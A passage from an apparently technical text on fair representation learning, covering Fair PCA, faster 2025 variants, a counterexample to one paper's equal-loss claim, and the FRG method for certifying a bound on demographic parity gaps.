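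Reconstruction error can differ between groups even when no variable is hidden. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) applied ordinary PCA to photographs of faces, each with 1,764 pixels, and it reconstructed women's faces less accurately than men's. With 20 dimensions, the gap was up to 10 percent of the total error. The gap remained when they sampled women and men with equal probability, so unequal numbers of photographs were not the only cause.

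In Fair PCA, a group's loss is its reconstruction error minus the lowest error possible if the directions were chosen for that group alone. If women's photographs have an error of 12 with the shared directions and 9 with their own best ones, their loss is 3. Fair PCA makes the larger of the two groups' average losses as small as possible, and at the best solution the two losses are equal. It does not equalize the errors themselves because one group may be harder to compress whatever the method. Equalizing errors could then mean reconstructing the other group's records less accurately without improving anyone's.

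This remedy has drawbacks. Samadi and colleagues' algorithm needs one extra dimension for two groups, or k − 1 for k groups, to guarantee the best loss possible with the original number of dimensions. In the face data, the loss fell for women but rose for men. The optimization is also slow when the records have many columns.

Two papers from 2025 address speed. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila, 2025) chooses one direction after another, so a user can drop the last few and still have a fair solution. For two groups, the method equalizes the sum of the losses measured at each step, but it does not guarantee equal losses for more than two. On COMPAS it took 0.7 seconds, compared with 143 seconds for an improved version of the 2018 approach, and its overall error was similar to that of ordinary PCA. The method needs to know everyone's group.

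Rathore and Manwani (2025), in *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition*, look for directions along which the columns are uncorrelated within each group. Their method took 12.5 seconds on an obesity dataset, compared with 514 seconds for Samadi and colleagues' method. They claim that an exact solution gives both groups equal losses, but this is not true in general. Suppose two columns are uncorrelated in both groups, with variances of 3 and 1 in one group and 1 and 2 in the other. The columns are then an exact solution. If only the first column is kept, the first group's error is no larger than with its own best single direction, but the second group's is larger by 1. Rathore and Manwani report overall errors and not each group's loss, so their experiments do not resolve the issue.

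Equalizing the loss is a different aim from hiding the group, as Samadi and colleagues say. The constant encoder hides gender, but in the loan file it leaves an income error of 61 for women and 54 for men. In Rathore and Manwani's results on real data for law students, Samadi and colleagues' method with five dimensions raised the overall error from 0.65 to 0.88 but barely changed the squared distance between the average woman and the average man, from 0.97 to 0.95.

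### A certified limit on the parity gap

Parity itself is hard to promise, because a small gap in one sample may be larger in the next. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the data owner choose two numbers: ε, the largest acceptable parity gap, and δ, the acceptable risk of releasing an encoder that exceeds it. Their method, FRG, aims to ensure that

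P(no decision based on Z has a parity gap above ε) ≥ 1 − δ

If ε is 8 points and δ is 0.1, at least nine in ten runs on fresh training data should either produce an encoder that keeps every later decision within 8 points or end with the message "No Solution Found". The 90 percent refers to runs of the method, not to people or decisions. FRG works as follows:

1. It sets aside a tenth of the training data for a final test.
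2. On the rest, it trains an encoder whose output, together with S, allows a decoder to rebuild the records, and which seems likely to pass the test.
3. It freezes the encoder and trains an adversary to predict S from Z.
4. It runs the adversary on the reserved data and calculates an upper confidence limit for the adversary's parity gap. It releases the encoder only if that limit is at most ε.

The test uses the adversary because the best guess about S is also the decision with the largest parity gap. If the encoder fails the test, FRG does not try another on the reserved data, because with repeated tests an encoder could pass by luck.

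Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on census and health data, training each method 20 times for every value of ε, with δ at 0.1. They tuned every method to keep the parity gap within ε on validation data. Four methods, including Madras and colleagues' adversarial method, did so but often exceeded ε on test data for the same task. Those settings would have looked acceptable on a trade-off curve drawn from the validation results.

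The methods failed more often when the later user tried to predict S, as someone seeking the most unequal decision would. Moyer and colleagues' method, which had stayed within the limit when predicting income, also exceeded it more often in this case. A sixth method, FARE, provides its own certificates. Its actual gaps were small, but the gaps it certified were often several times larger than ε.

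FRG stayed within ε in at least 90 percent of runs and found a solution at least 90 percent of the time. Its predictions were usually more accurate than those of the other methods that reliably met the limit. Twenty runs are only a rough check on a 10 percent risk, because even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent.

The proof assumes that the final test uses the best possible adversary, but in practice FRG trains an ordinary neural network, so a recipient with a better classifier could exceed ε. Luo and colleagues considered mathematical upper bounds that need no adversary, but found them too loose to be useful. The guarantee also assumes that later records come from the same population as the training data and the reserved sample is large.

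A certificate of parity does not limit differences in error rates. The lender with codes A and B would pass with a parity gap of zero. Luo and colleagues show how to certify equalized odds by running the test separately on people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, using half of δ for each. This requires labels for the later task, so the owner has to know the task before releasing the data.
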